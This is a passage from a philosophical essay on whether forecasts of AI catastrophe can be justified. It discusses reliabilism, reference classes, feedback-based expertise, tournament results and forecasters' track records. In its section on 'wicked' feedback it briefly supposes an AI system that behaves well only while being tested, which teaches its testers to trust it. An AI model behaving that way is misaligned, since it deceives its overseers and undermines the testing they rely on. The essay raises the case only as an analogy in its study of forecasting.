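Comesaña's solution is probably the best of these for a forecaster who can't state her grounds. As Pettigrew applies it to credences, the relevant process is giving 10% to catastrophe on the basis of whatever the forecaster relied on. There is a fact about what that was, even if she can't say it. The solution also gives a single process type, so nobody has to choose between "forecasting AI" and "forecasting decades ahead".

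Such specific types may leave out how the person got from the ground to the belief. Conee and Feldman imagine Jones, who notices the tiny notches that only elm leaves have. He counts them, divides by six, gets nine, which he thinks is the magic number for elms, and concludes that the tree is an elm. Smith notices the same notches and knows what elms look like. If the type includes only the ground and the belief, both are perfectly reliable. Likewise, one forecaster might see that serious AI incidents have doubled in a year and weigh what this means, while another feeds the figure into a lucky formula. If both arrive at 10%, the type is the same. Comesaña could reply that Jones's ground includes his unjustified views about magic numbers, but then whether Jones and Smith share a type depends a good deal on how fully one describes their grounds.

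Since the forecaster has used her grounds only once, the success rate has to come from other possible worlds in which she has them. If control is very hard in all the nearby worlds, a catastrophe may follow in nearly all of them. Comesaña's solution therefore does not settle the choice of D. Counting her other forecasts, as Tang does with Ida's beliefs about Darwin, would bring back the question of which forecasts are similar enough.

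### The reference class problem, and whether internalists escape it

The generality problem concerns types of forecasting. Statisticians have a similar problem with types of event, called the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability seems to depend on which one people use. An AI catastrophe looks very unlikely if it is classed as a disaster caused by a new technology, and much less unlikely if it is classed as the displacement of a species by a more capable one. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. If an event belonged to two classes with different frequencies and nobody had figures for the overlap, he thought people had to collect some. But there are no cases of a dangerous new technology that was also a more capable rival, so there are no figures to collect.

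Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem arises for every leading account of probability that is substantial enough to guide anyone, not only for those that define probability as frequency. In his view, the accounts that escape it do so by putting so few limits on probabilities that they give no guidance. Subjective Bayesians, for example, don't have to choose a class, but they also have no grounds for criticizing Ira.

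Michael Bishop calls the generality problem "everybody's problem", and other epistemologists make similar claims. Comesaña argues that every theory of justification has to distinguish a belief based on good evidence from the same belief based on wishful thinking, so every theory needs an account of what a belief is based on. He thinks reliabilists can then use that account to pick out the relevant process.

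Internalists don't measure success rates, so they don't need to find the one type of process whose success rate counts. But they still have to explain why a body of evidence supports 10% and not 1%. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aafira is 90% confident of sun tomorrow because about nine in ten days like today have been followed by a sunny one. Most internalists would accept this as an excellent reason, but it depends on a judgement about which days are like today. To give a reason of this form, the catastrophe forecaster would have to say which past events are like the arrival of very capable AI.

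An internalist could say instead that the evidence supports 10% directly, as a matter of logic, without any comparison class. Tang doubts this explains much. If "the evidence makes this 10% likely" only means that a person with that evidence ought to be 10% confident, it can't also explain why she ought to be. Feldman and Conee, who think a belief should fit the evidence, face the same question about what fit is.

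The internalist's best reply is that people only have to choose a reference class reasonably given what they know, even if it isn't the correct one. That seems fair to the forecaster, but it also means that two people who know the same things might reasonably choose different classes and be justified in giving the same event probabilities of 1% and 10%. An access internalist would want a forecaster to be able to find her reason for choosing one class over another, which is hard for someone who can't say how she reached her number.

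Dutant and Olsson mention another approach, proposed by Mark Wunderlich in 2003. He lists the reliability of every type instead of choosing one, and a belief's justification depends on the whole list. For Smith's belief about the maple, most of the sensible entries would be high, so the choice between them would hardly matter. For a superforecaster's 10% for 2060, the list would have figures for broad types, such as forecasting in general, but blanks for the types most like her estimate. An official who filled the blanks with the broad figures would be assuming that her skill carries over from questions with known answers to one whose answer is unknown.

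## Whether skill at judging catastrophe could have been learned without feedback

An official who can't score a forecaster's estimates of AI catastrophe can still ask how she could have learned to make them well. Psychologists know a fair amount about when experience improves people's judgement and when it only makes them more confident. The right kind of practice would be some evidence that the forecaster is reliable, and the official needs such evidence on either theory of justification.

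### What Kahneman and Klein agreed on

Gary Klein spent much of his career studying experts with good intuitions, such as firefighting commanders, while Daniel Kahneman spent much of his studying intuitions that go wrong. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed, as they report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein 2009). They adopt Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back an answer stored in memory. Learning this skill therefore requires an environment whose cues have a stable relation to what happens next, and long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback. Without a chance to learn, they say, a correct intuition could only be a lucky accident or magic. Reliabilists also allow for inborn abilities, but natural selection has had no opportunity to give anyone an inborn ability to judge AI catastrophe.

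The expert doesn't have to know what the cues are. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how they knew. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings at another hospital and wrote a programme to teach the cues to new nurses, who could learn them much as novices learned to look for the chicken sexers' bead.

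Early in his career, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training as a psychologist in the Israeli army, and felt he could tell how well each one would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident about each new candidate. Feedback can't teach someone to predict an outcome if there are no good cues to learn from.

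Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that found expertise in livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, and poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. People can develop skill even when outcomes are uncertain. Poker players can learn to recognize good bets even though they often lose them, so a forecaster could in principle learn to recognize a 10% risk.

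They also warn against judging an intuition by how confident the person is. Confidence depends largely on how consistent a person's information is, so evidence that is both flimsy and repetitive can make people very sure. A researcher who has heard one argument for AI catastrophe from twenty colleagues may be in this position. Numbers can also influence people without their noticing. People who are first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 give much higher estimates of its price than people who are first asked about $30,000, and they confidently deny that the first number affected them. A forecaster who has often heard Hinton's 10% could easily come to feel that 10% is right.

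### Which parts of the estimate give feedback

A catastrophe estimate combines several judgements, mainly about how fast AI will improve, whether systems will behave as intended, whether people will contain the failures, and whether an uncontained failure would end in catastrophe. People have had much more practice at some of these judgements than at others.

Forecasters can learn a good deal about the speed of AI progress because new systems come out every few months and researchers measure what they can do. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes someone who made ten predictions about what AIs would be able to do by the end of the year and could already assess them in August. But quick feedback teaches people about short periods. As *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) points out, "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule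 for forecasts of the near future but may be a bad one for the distant future.

A researcher's unexplained sense of danger probably deserves the most trust when it concerns whether systems behave as intended. She can guess how a system will misbehave, run it, and find out the same afternoon, and she can do this thousands of times. But what she learns may not apply to much more capable systems. Kahneman and Klein mention experienced firefighters who faced a situation they had had no chance to learn about, in a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding.

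Feedback can also mislead, in environments that Robin Hogarth called "wicked". An early 20th-century physician had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and he was often right because he infected them by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands. Similarly, an AI system that behaved well only when people were testing it would teach its testers to trust it. Warnings can have the opposite problem, because they can prevent the outcome they predict. If a researcher predicts a dangerous fault and engineers fix it, the failure never happens, and she can't tell whether she was right.

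Engineers who work on containment learn from drills and from failures that somebody noticed and stopped. They have had no practice with a failure that people tried to stop and could not, on a scale approaching catastrophe, so experience may teach them which safeguards catch ordinary faults but not how the safeguards as a whole fail.

Nobody has had any feedback on whether an uncontained failure would end in catastrophe. A forecaster can imagine how events might go, and Kahneman and Klein think fire commanders learned partly from imagined fires. But the commanders had also fought many real fires, which would have corrected their imagination. A forecaster who only rehearses stories about AI will get better at telling them, and since coherent stories make people confident, she may become more certain without becoming more accurate.

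This last judgement alone can account for the difference between a low estimate and a high one. Suppose two forecasters agree that there is an 80% chance of highly capable AI by some date, a 50% chance that it then misbehaves seriously, and a 25% chance that people then fail to contain it. These multiply to 10% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25). If one forecaster thinks that catastrophe would certainly follow and the other thinks it would follow one time in ten, their totals are 10% and 1%. Both could be excellent judges of AI systems, with years of feedback, and still have no trained skill in judging whether catastrophe would follow.

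A forecaster who has only a feeling that the total risk is 10% can't tell how much of that feeling comes from the parts of the judgement she has practised. Kahneman and Klein say that professionals and the people watching them both find it hard to see where expertise stops. But Klein's experts in fields with clear feedback, such as weather forecasting and engineering, tended to refuse requests outside their competence. A researcher who confidently predicts next month's test results but won't give a probability of extinction may therefore be showing the same good judgement.

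### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Kahneman and Klein classed long-term political forecasting as a "zero-validity" environment, one whose outcomes are effectively unpredictable. They relied on Tetlock's research, in which experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Tetlock's group also collected 25-year forecasts, the last of which came due in 2022.

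Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of border changes and successful secessions. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of predicting them. Four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group specialized in nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group specialized in borders and secession. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base rate" columns show the score for always forecasting the frequency with which the events happened, which nobody could have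 known in advance.

| Years ahead | Proliferation: specialists | Proliferation: others | Proliferation: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Proliferation specialists did clearly better than other forecasters over 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. The specialists were also less prone to false alarms. Specialists in borders had no advantage, and errors on border questions grew about two and a half times as fast over time as errors on proliferation questions.

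The evidence is thin. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They also had to answer in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues treat the study as a proof of concept. Still, it counts against the idea that nobody can forecast politics decades ahead. The specialists can't have learned this skill from feedback on earlier 25-year forecasts.

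The forecasters who judged nuclear proliferation well probably did so by understanding what a country needs to build a bomb and why it might want one. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that their forecasts might be reproduced by asking whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it thinks its existence is under threat, and whether alliances, sanctions or attacks could change its mind. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. So the best evidence for skill without long-range feedback comes from people who could say a good deal about their grounds. They also had cases to learn from, since several countries had already built bombs and others, such as Sweden, had given up trying.

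Forecasts of nuclear war are a closer parallel to AI catastrophe. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If there had been a nuclear war in those years, they would have scored worse, with an average logarithmic penalty of 3.21 against 2.63. The absence of war doesn't show that the risk was low, because even a 5% risk every year would leave a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without one (0.95²⁵). The two groups gave nearly the same estimates for the next hundred years, 40% and 42%, so their earlier scores wouldn't help anyone choose between them. People who gave high estimates tended to believe that nuclear deterrence in general is fragile.

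There is little other evidence about forecasts this far ahead. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy looked for some and found that most old forecasts, such as a 1964 prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, were too vague to score or gave no probabilities. Most forecasts in the tournaments that identified the first superforecasters covered only the next one to six months, so even superforecasters have had very little practice at forecasting this far ahead.

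### Forecasters with plenty of feedback

AI forecasting systems have had far more practice than any person. Developers train the underlying models on enormous amounts of text and can score the systems' forecasts on many resolved questions. Kahneman and Klein think simple formulas often beat experts because, where cues are weak, a formula can detect faint regularities and apply them consistently, which gives some reason to expect AI systems to do well too.

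An AI forecasting system typically breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and combines the forecasts of several models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It returned 7% after five minutes, with 212 sources, for $8. A second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

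In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* still found superforecasters modestly ahead of the best model on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though it compared them with human forecasts from 2024. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) used current human forecasts and found that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap well within chance and down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

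Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the ForecastBench comparison uses superforecasters who worked largely alone and seldom updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer. Its more important point is that ForecastBench shows the AI systems the current prediction-market price on some questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten the price. These included the superforecasters' median, so the failing isn't peculiar to machines.

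Repeating a good market price is a reliable process, so a reliabilist should accept it. But the price is good because traders expect to make money by being right. A market on human extinction could never pay the winners, so nobody would have a good financial reason to correct the price that a system relied on.

These systems give reasons for their forecasts, but people can't assume that those reasons produced the forecasts. The explanation is more output from the same system, which might have arrived at a figure such as 7% in some other way. Users therefore have to rely mainly on the system's record, which makes these systems a good test of how far reliabilism can go.

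### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to follow. In *Grounds for trust* (2018) they argue that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if it is a reliable process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán extends this view, which they call computational reliabilism, to machine learning in *Beyond transparency* (2025). He opposes the view that people need transparency, an account of how an algorithm's inner workings produce its output. His *In defense of reliabilist epistemology* objects that transparency leads to a regress, presumably because an explanation of the algorithm can justify its output only if something else justifies trust in the explanation.

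According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Durán recognizes three kinds of evidence, besides a record of successes, that an algorithm is reliable: sound design and maintenance, a basis in established science or expert assessment, and acceptance by the communities that use it. An AI forecasting system could have all three for next month's inflation figures. For AI catastrophe, there is no established science to build in, and experts disagree too much to assess the output. Acceptance could even mislead, because people who trusted a system on inflation might also trust it on extinction.

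Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the theory to medical AI, which drew several replies. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of the arguments compelling but pointed to a gap between epistemic and normative justification. A doctor may be justified in believing a system's diagnosis without being justified in treating the patient on that basis. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma say the commentators' most prominent worry was whether computational reliabilism is a good alternative to transparency.

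### How far the record reaches

Nearly all of the systems' scored forecasts are about the near future. All 297 questions scored in the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament were due to resolve between January and May. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that ForecastBench's resolved questions skew towards the shortest periods, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another system, describes the benchmark as relatively easy.

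The record is still relevant to some new questions. Each election is unique, but a system can learn from the many earlier ones. It can also learn from thousands of cases how fast AI improves and how current systems fail. It has no comparable cases to show whether an uncontained failure would end in catastrophe, so there it has to rely on analogies and on what people have written. Agreement among several systems on this question is weak evidence, because they learned from much the same text.

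Small probabilities are hard to check even when the outcomes are known. Suppose a system gives a 1% probability to each of a hundred unusual events whose real chance is 3%. There is about a one in five chance that at most one of them will happen, and the system will then look well calibrated. The error would worsen its Brier score by only 0.0004 on average. So a system could equal the superforecasters on ForecastBench and still underestimate the chance of rare disasters by a factor of three.

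Astral Codex Ten also asked two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres, and they gave it probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. The blog's author, who supports a movement working for such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside what the systems are good at, though he admitted that this was the first time they had really challenged his worldview. He may well be right about their limits, but he can't establish that from their scores on elections and interest rates.

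## What resolved forecasts show about estimates that cannot resolve

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people gave probabilities of human extinction and also answered shorter-range questions that could later be scored. Some were superforecasters, and the others were experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, so the organizers could check whether the people who did best on them tended to give higher or lower estimates of catastrophe.

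A few months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had written in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find short-range questions that can stand in for the long-range outcome.

### 3% and 0.38%

The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Estimates also varied widely within each group. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

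The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, although they had months to argue with each other and the organizers offered money for persuading people. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons participants wrote down and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and wipe people out by accident. They found no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster. They conclude that these forecasters' hunches are no more credible than anyone else's.

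That conclusion is a bit hasty. Chicken sexers can also say little about how they do it, and a reliabilist would check how accurate the hunches are before dismissing them. But the tournament also produced some evidence about where the numbers came from, and it is not very reassuring.

People who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risk. If their AI estimates came only from knowledge of AI, we would expect little correlation with their nuclear estimates. Part of an AI estimate probably comes from a general outlook, which might be a well-founded view of how badly governments handle emergencies or might just be dread. In either case, the forecaster's past predictions of other disasters are relevant too.

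The experts were also an unusual group. One reader commenting on the announcement quoted the organizers' figure that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

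The organizers separately surveyed members of the public and found that asking for the probability of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") rather than as a percentage lowered the answers by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute thought the wording would have affected experts and superforecasters less, but offered this only as a personal opinion. Someone who would write 2% on one form and 1 in 50,000 on another may well have grounds for worrying about AI, but it is hard to believe that they have grounds for either number.

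### The 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

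The scoring doesn't support Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 advice that anyone who uses these extinction estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters'. They gave that advice because earlier research had found that specialists forecast worse.

The experts did better on AI, though neither group did well. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

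| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four tests aren't independent, because AI in general improving faster than people expected could account for all four results. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, while treating them as a single test gives only about 3 to 1. The right figure is probably closer to 3 to 1.

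It also isn't clear that the experts did better on AI because they knew more about it. On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields, the experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did. Experts who tend to overestimate progress in their own field would produce the same pattern, doing better than the superforecasters on AI and worse on hydrogen. This evidence is only suggestive, because different people answered the two sets of questions.

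Individual forecasters of either kind failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median was weakly better than assuming no change but no better than extending the trend.

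None of this helps much with estimating the risk of extinction. A rule that predicts no change gives extinction a probability of zero, and it will look right every year that people survive to check it. Extending a trend fails when the trend breaks, as it would in a catastrophe. A participant in the online discussion *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?* observes that nobody could have predicted nuclear weapons by extrapolating the power of chemical explosives.

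The organizers also divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These track records therefore don't help the official choose between 3% and 0.38%.

But the result doesn't show that skill at short-range forecasting is irrelevant to long-range risk. There were only 38 questions, many had nothing to do with AI, and participants' accuracy differed so little that a real connection could easily have gone undetected. Other evidence is just as weak. Another reader of the announcement noticed that three of the forecasters whom the blogger Scott Alexander had singled out for strong results (the group Samotsvety, the Metaculus community and possibly Peter Wildeford) all give higher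 estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster, but added that the sample was tiny and confounded by social circles and by the reader's own higher estimates.

More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Who saw AI progress coming

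Many more forecasts have resolved since 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd thinks that someone who expected what they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have forecast fairly well.

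AI progressed in mathematics faster than nearly everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an unsolved problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His FrontierMath forecast was more optimistic than most, but AI had already reached 94% by September 2026.

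Todd can identify two mistakes in his forecasting. He split the difference between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one. He also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as a small step, when it is about as big as a rise from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports that his forecasts then improved. A forecaster with only a feeling could have revised it, but would have had no stated method to correct.

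Company leaders are not necessarily the most reliable forecasters. They raise money by promising rapid progress, and might well have promised the same if progress had been slow. On a measure like Dunn's, which counts how a process would do in nearby possible worlds as well as in this one, their forecasts could have been right without being reliable.

Perhaps the best evidence on how much a good record supports a forecaster's other estimates comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the detailed scenario *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with what had happened and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts anyone made. In August 2026, Lifland,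 Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident".

Less than three months later they changed their minds substantially. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, mostly because AI was doing some of the work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with the settings of the most bullish of them. All of them now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

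People who make many forecasts will sometimes see 4% events happen, so one such surprise doesn't discredit them. But these forecasters have an unusually good record, they were working on the part of the problem with the fastest feedback, and their confidence was rising just before the surprise. It would be odd to expect anyone's judgement to be steadier on the parts with no feedback. They also concluded that companies are not on track to align such a system, meaning to make it reliably do what people intend. They may be right, but their record on the speed of AI progress doesn't test that conclusion.

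### A bet on the mathematical olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers with very different views on how AI will develop, looked for a prediction that would distinguish those views. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano recorded the probabilities from their exchange in November 2021. He gave less than 8% to an AI winning gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. An AI reached gold level in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that the question had resolved as yes.

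Christiano had calculated in advance how much this result should change the weight given to each forecaster. If Yudkowsky's figure is exactly 16%, his forecast made the result twice as likely as Christiano's did, so someone who gave them equal weight before should now give Yudkowsky double the weight of Christiano. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained a factor of only 1.1 (0.92/0.84). Yudkowsky therefore gained from a result that he may have thought was unlikely.

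Suppose a listener gives 10% weight to a forecaster who thinks extinction is 99% likely and 90% to one who thinks it is 10% likely. The weighted average is about 19%. If the more pessimistic forecaster then wins a bet like this one, on a school mathematics contest, and the listener doubles the odds on that forecaster, the listener's estimate of the chance of human extinction rises by seven percentage points, to 26%.

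Christiano said that losing the bet would make him expect powerful AI sooner, raising his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and would be some evidence for a sudden takeoff. But he called the bet "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in, and thought other people could reasonably leave their weights mostly unchanged. One reader suggested a factor of 1.05 in place of 2, which would move the listener's average by less than half a point.

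### From speed to harm

Skill at forecasting benchmarks bears directly on only one part of a catastrophe estimate, the speed of AI improvement. If a forecaster raises her probability of highly capable AI by some date from 40% to 80%, her catastrophe estimate doubles, provided the rest of her reasoning stays the same. If she started at 80%, becoming certain would raise her estimate by only a quarter.

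The superforecasters' poor record on AI could explain only part of the disagreement in the tournament. They more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction by 2100 when the organizers asked them to suppose that AI would match or transform human work by 2070. Four times 0.38% is about 1.5%. So even if they came to accept that AI would advance that fast, their median would be only about half the AI experts' 3%, and the experts' figure would presumably rise too on the same supposition. The remaining disagreement is about harm, and neither group's forecasts of harm have been scored.

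A forecaster's record on AI progress can be some evidence for her judgement of AI's dangers. She may have foreseen rapid progress because she understands how these systems learn, and the same understanding could help her foresee how they will misbehave. But she may also have foreseen it because she believed a company's press releases, or because she always expects technology to move fast. The number of correct forecasts doesn't distinguish these cases. Her account of how she made them might, so her audience may lose useful evidence if she can't give one.

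Forecasts of AI's consequences have so far gone rather differently from forecasts of its capabilities. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and judges that they were right. So a person could be badly wrong about what AI would be able to do and right about its short-run effects. This offers only slight comfort to those who expect little harm, because slow economic effects are compatible with a sudden disaster.

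Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at predicting some AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting others, but they don't think it is evidence of skill at predicting extinction. A forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year wouldn't persuade them, and they think extinction from AI is just as far from anything a forecaster has practised on. The comparison is too strong for someone who has spent years correctly predicting how AI systems fail, but it seems about right for a superforecaster whose record consists of elections and interest rates.

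### Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky did more than almost anyone to develop the arguments for AI risk, and by 2022 he was saying that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Many people gave his estimate a lot of weight. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel argued that they should give it no more weight than the estimate of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

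Garfinkel bases his case on Yudkowsky's older predictions. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky thought that transformative nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and that extinction would follow by default unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described a typical scenario in which a few programmers in a basement have some deep insights and write an AI that improves itself with very little computing power. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel sees a pattern of dramatic, overconfident claims.

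These failures are unusually relevant because one of them was a forecast of extinction that resolved. It closely resembles the current forecast, since both concern near-term doom from a new technology. Like other failed predictions of doom, it counts much more against someone who was close to certain than against someone who had said 10%.

Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked the examples, that a fuller survey would give a better impression, and that there was about a 50% chance he would want to correct something. After a long discussion, he conceded that he had not properly weighed the failures against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insight, and that the claim about deference therefore lacked support. He still thought the record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He added that originality is different from reliability, and that we have no reason to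 think the first person to take the laboratory-leak theory of Covid seriously is now the best judge of whether it is true.

One critic replied that people who break new ground will always have a mixed record, and that most others have a clean one only because they never made big claims. On this view, outsiders should learn from Yudkowsky which ideas deserve attention, and they can adjust his numbers for overconfidence before using them. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that the numbers matter a great deal to anyone who has to act. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one possible future in 10,000, so the work has one ten-thousandth of the value it would otherwise have. At 50%, it has half.

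Shah seems right about officials and funders, and the critic is probably right about researchers choosing what to study. But adjusting for overconfidence requires knowing how overconfident someone is, and a short list of failures that someone else selected is a poor way to measure it. The olympiad result, which came three years after Garfinkel's post, belongs on a fair list and would improve it. Even a fair list, though, would mostly concern what machines could do and when. The failed nanotechnology forecast is nearly the only entry about whether a technology would kill everyone.

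### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor deny an assumption behind all of this, that a long enough record would at least show who exaggerates small risks. They argue that a forecaster who gives AI extinction a 1% chance could have a better record than one who gives it one in a million, yet still be overestimating rare events by orders of magnitude. In their view, no scoring rule would adequately penalize that error.

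Their argument uses two imaginary forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. True probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They say that to have a 95% chance of seeing F score better than G, someone would have to score on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that G's error is "simply empirically undetectable".

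Write ε for G's floor of 0.01. F and G differ only when the true probability p is below ε, which is one question in a hundred. On such a question G's expected extra penalty is

- p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) with the logarithmic score
- (ε − p)² with the Brier score

Averaged over values of p from 0 to ε, these are about ε/4 (0.0025) and ε²/3 (0.000033). Averaged over all questions, including the 99 in 100 where F and G agree, they fall to about ε²/4 (0.000025) and ε³/3 (0.00000033).

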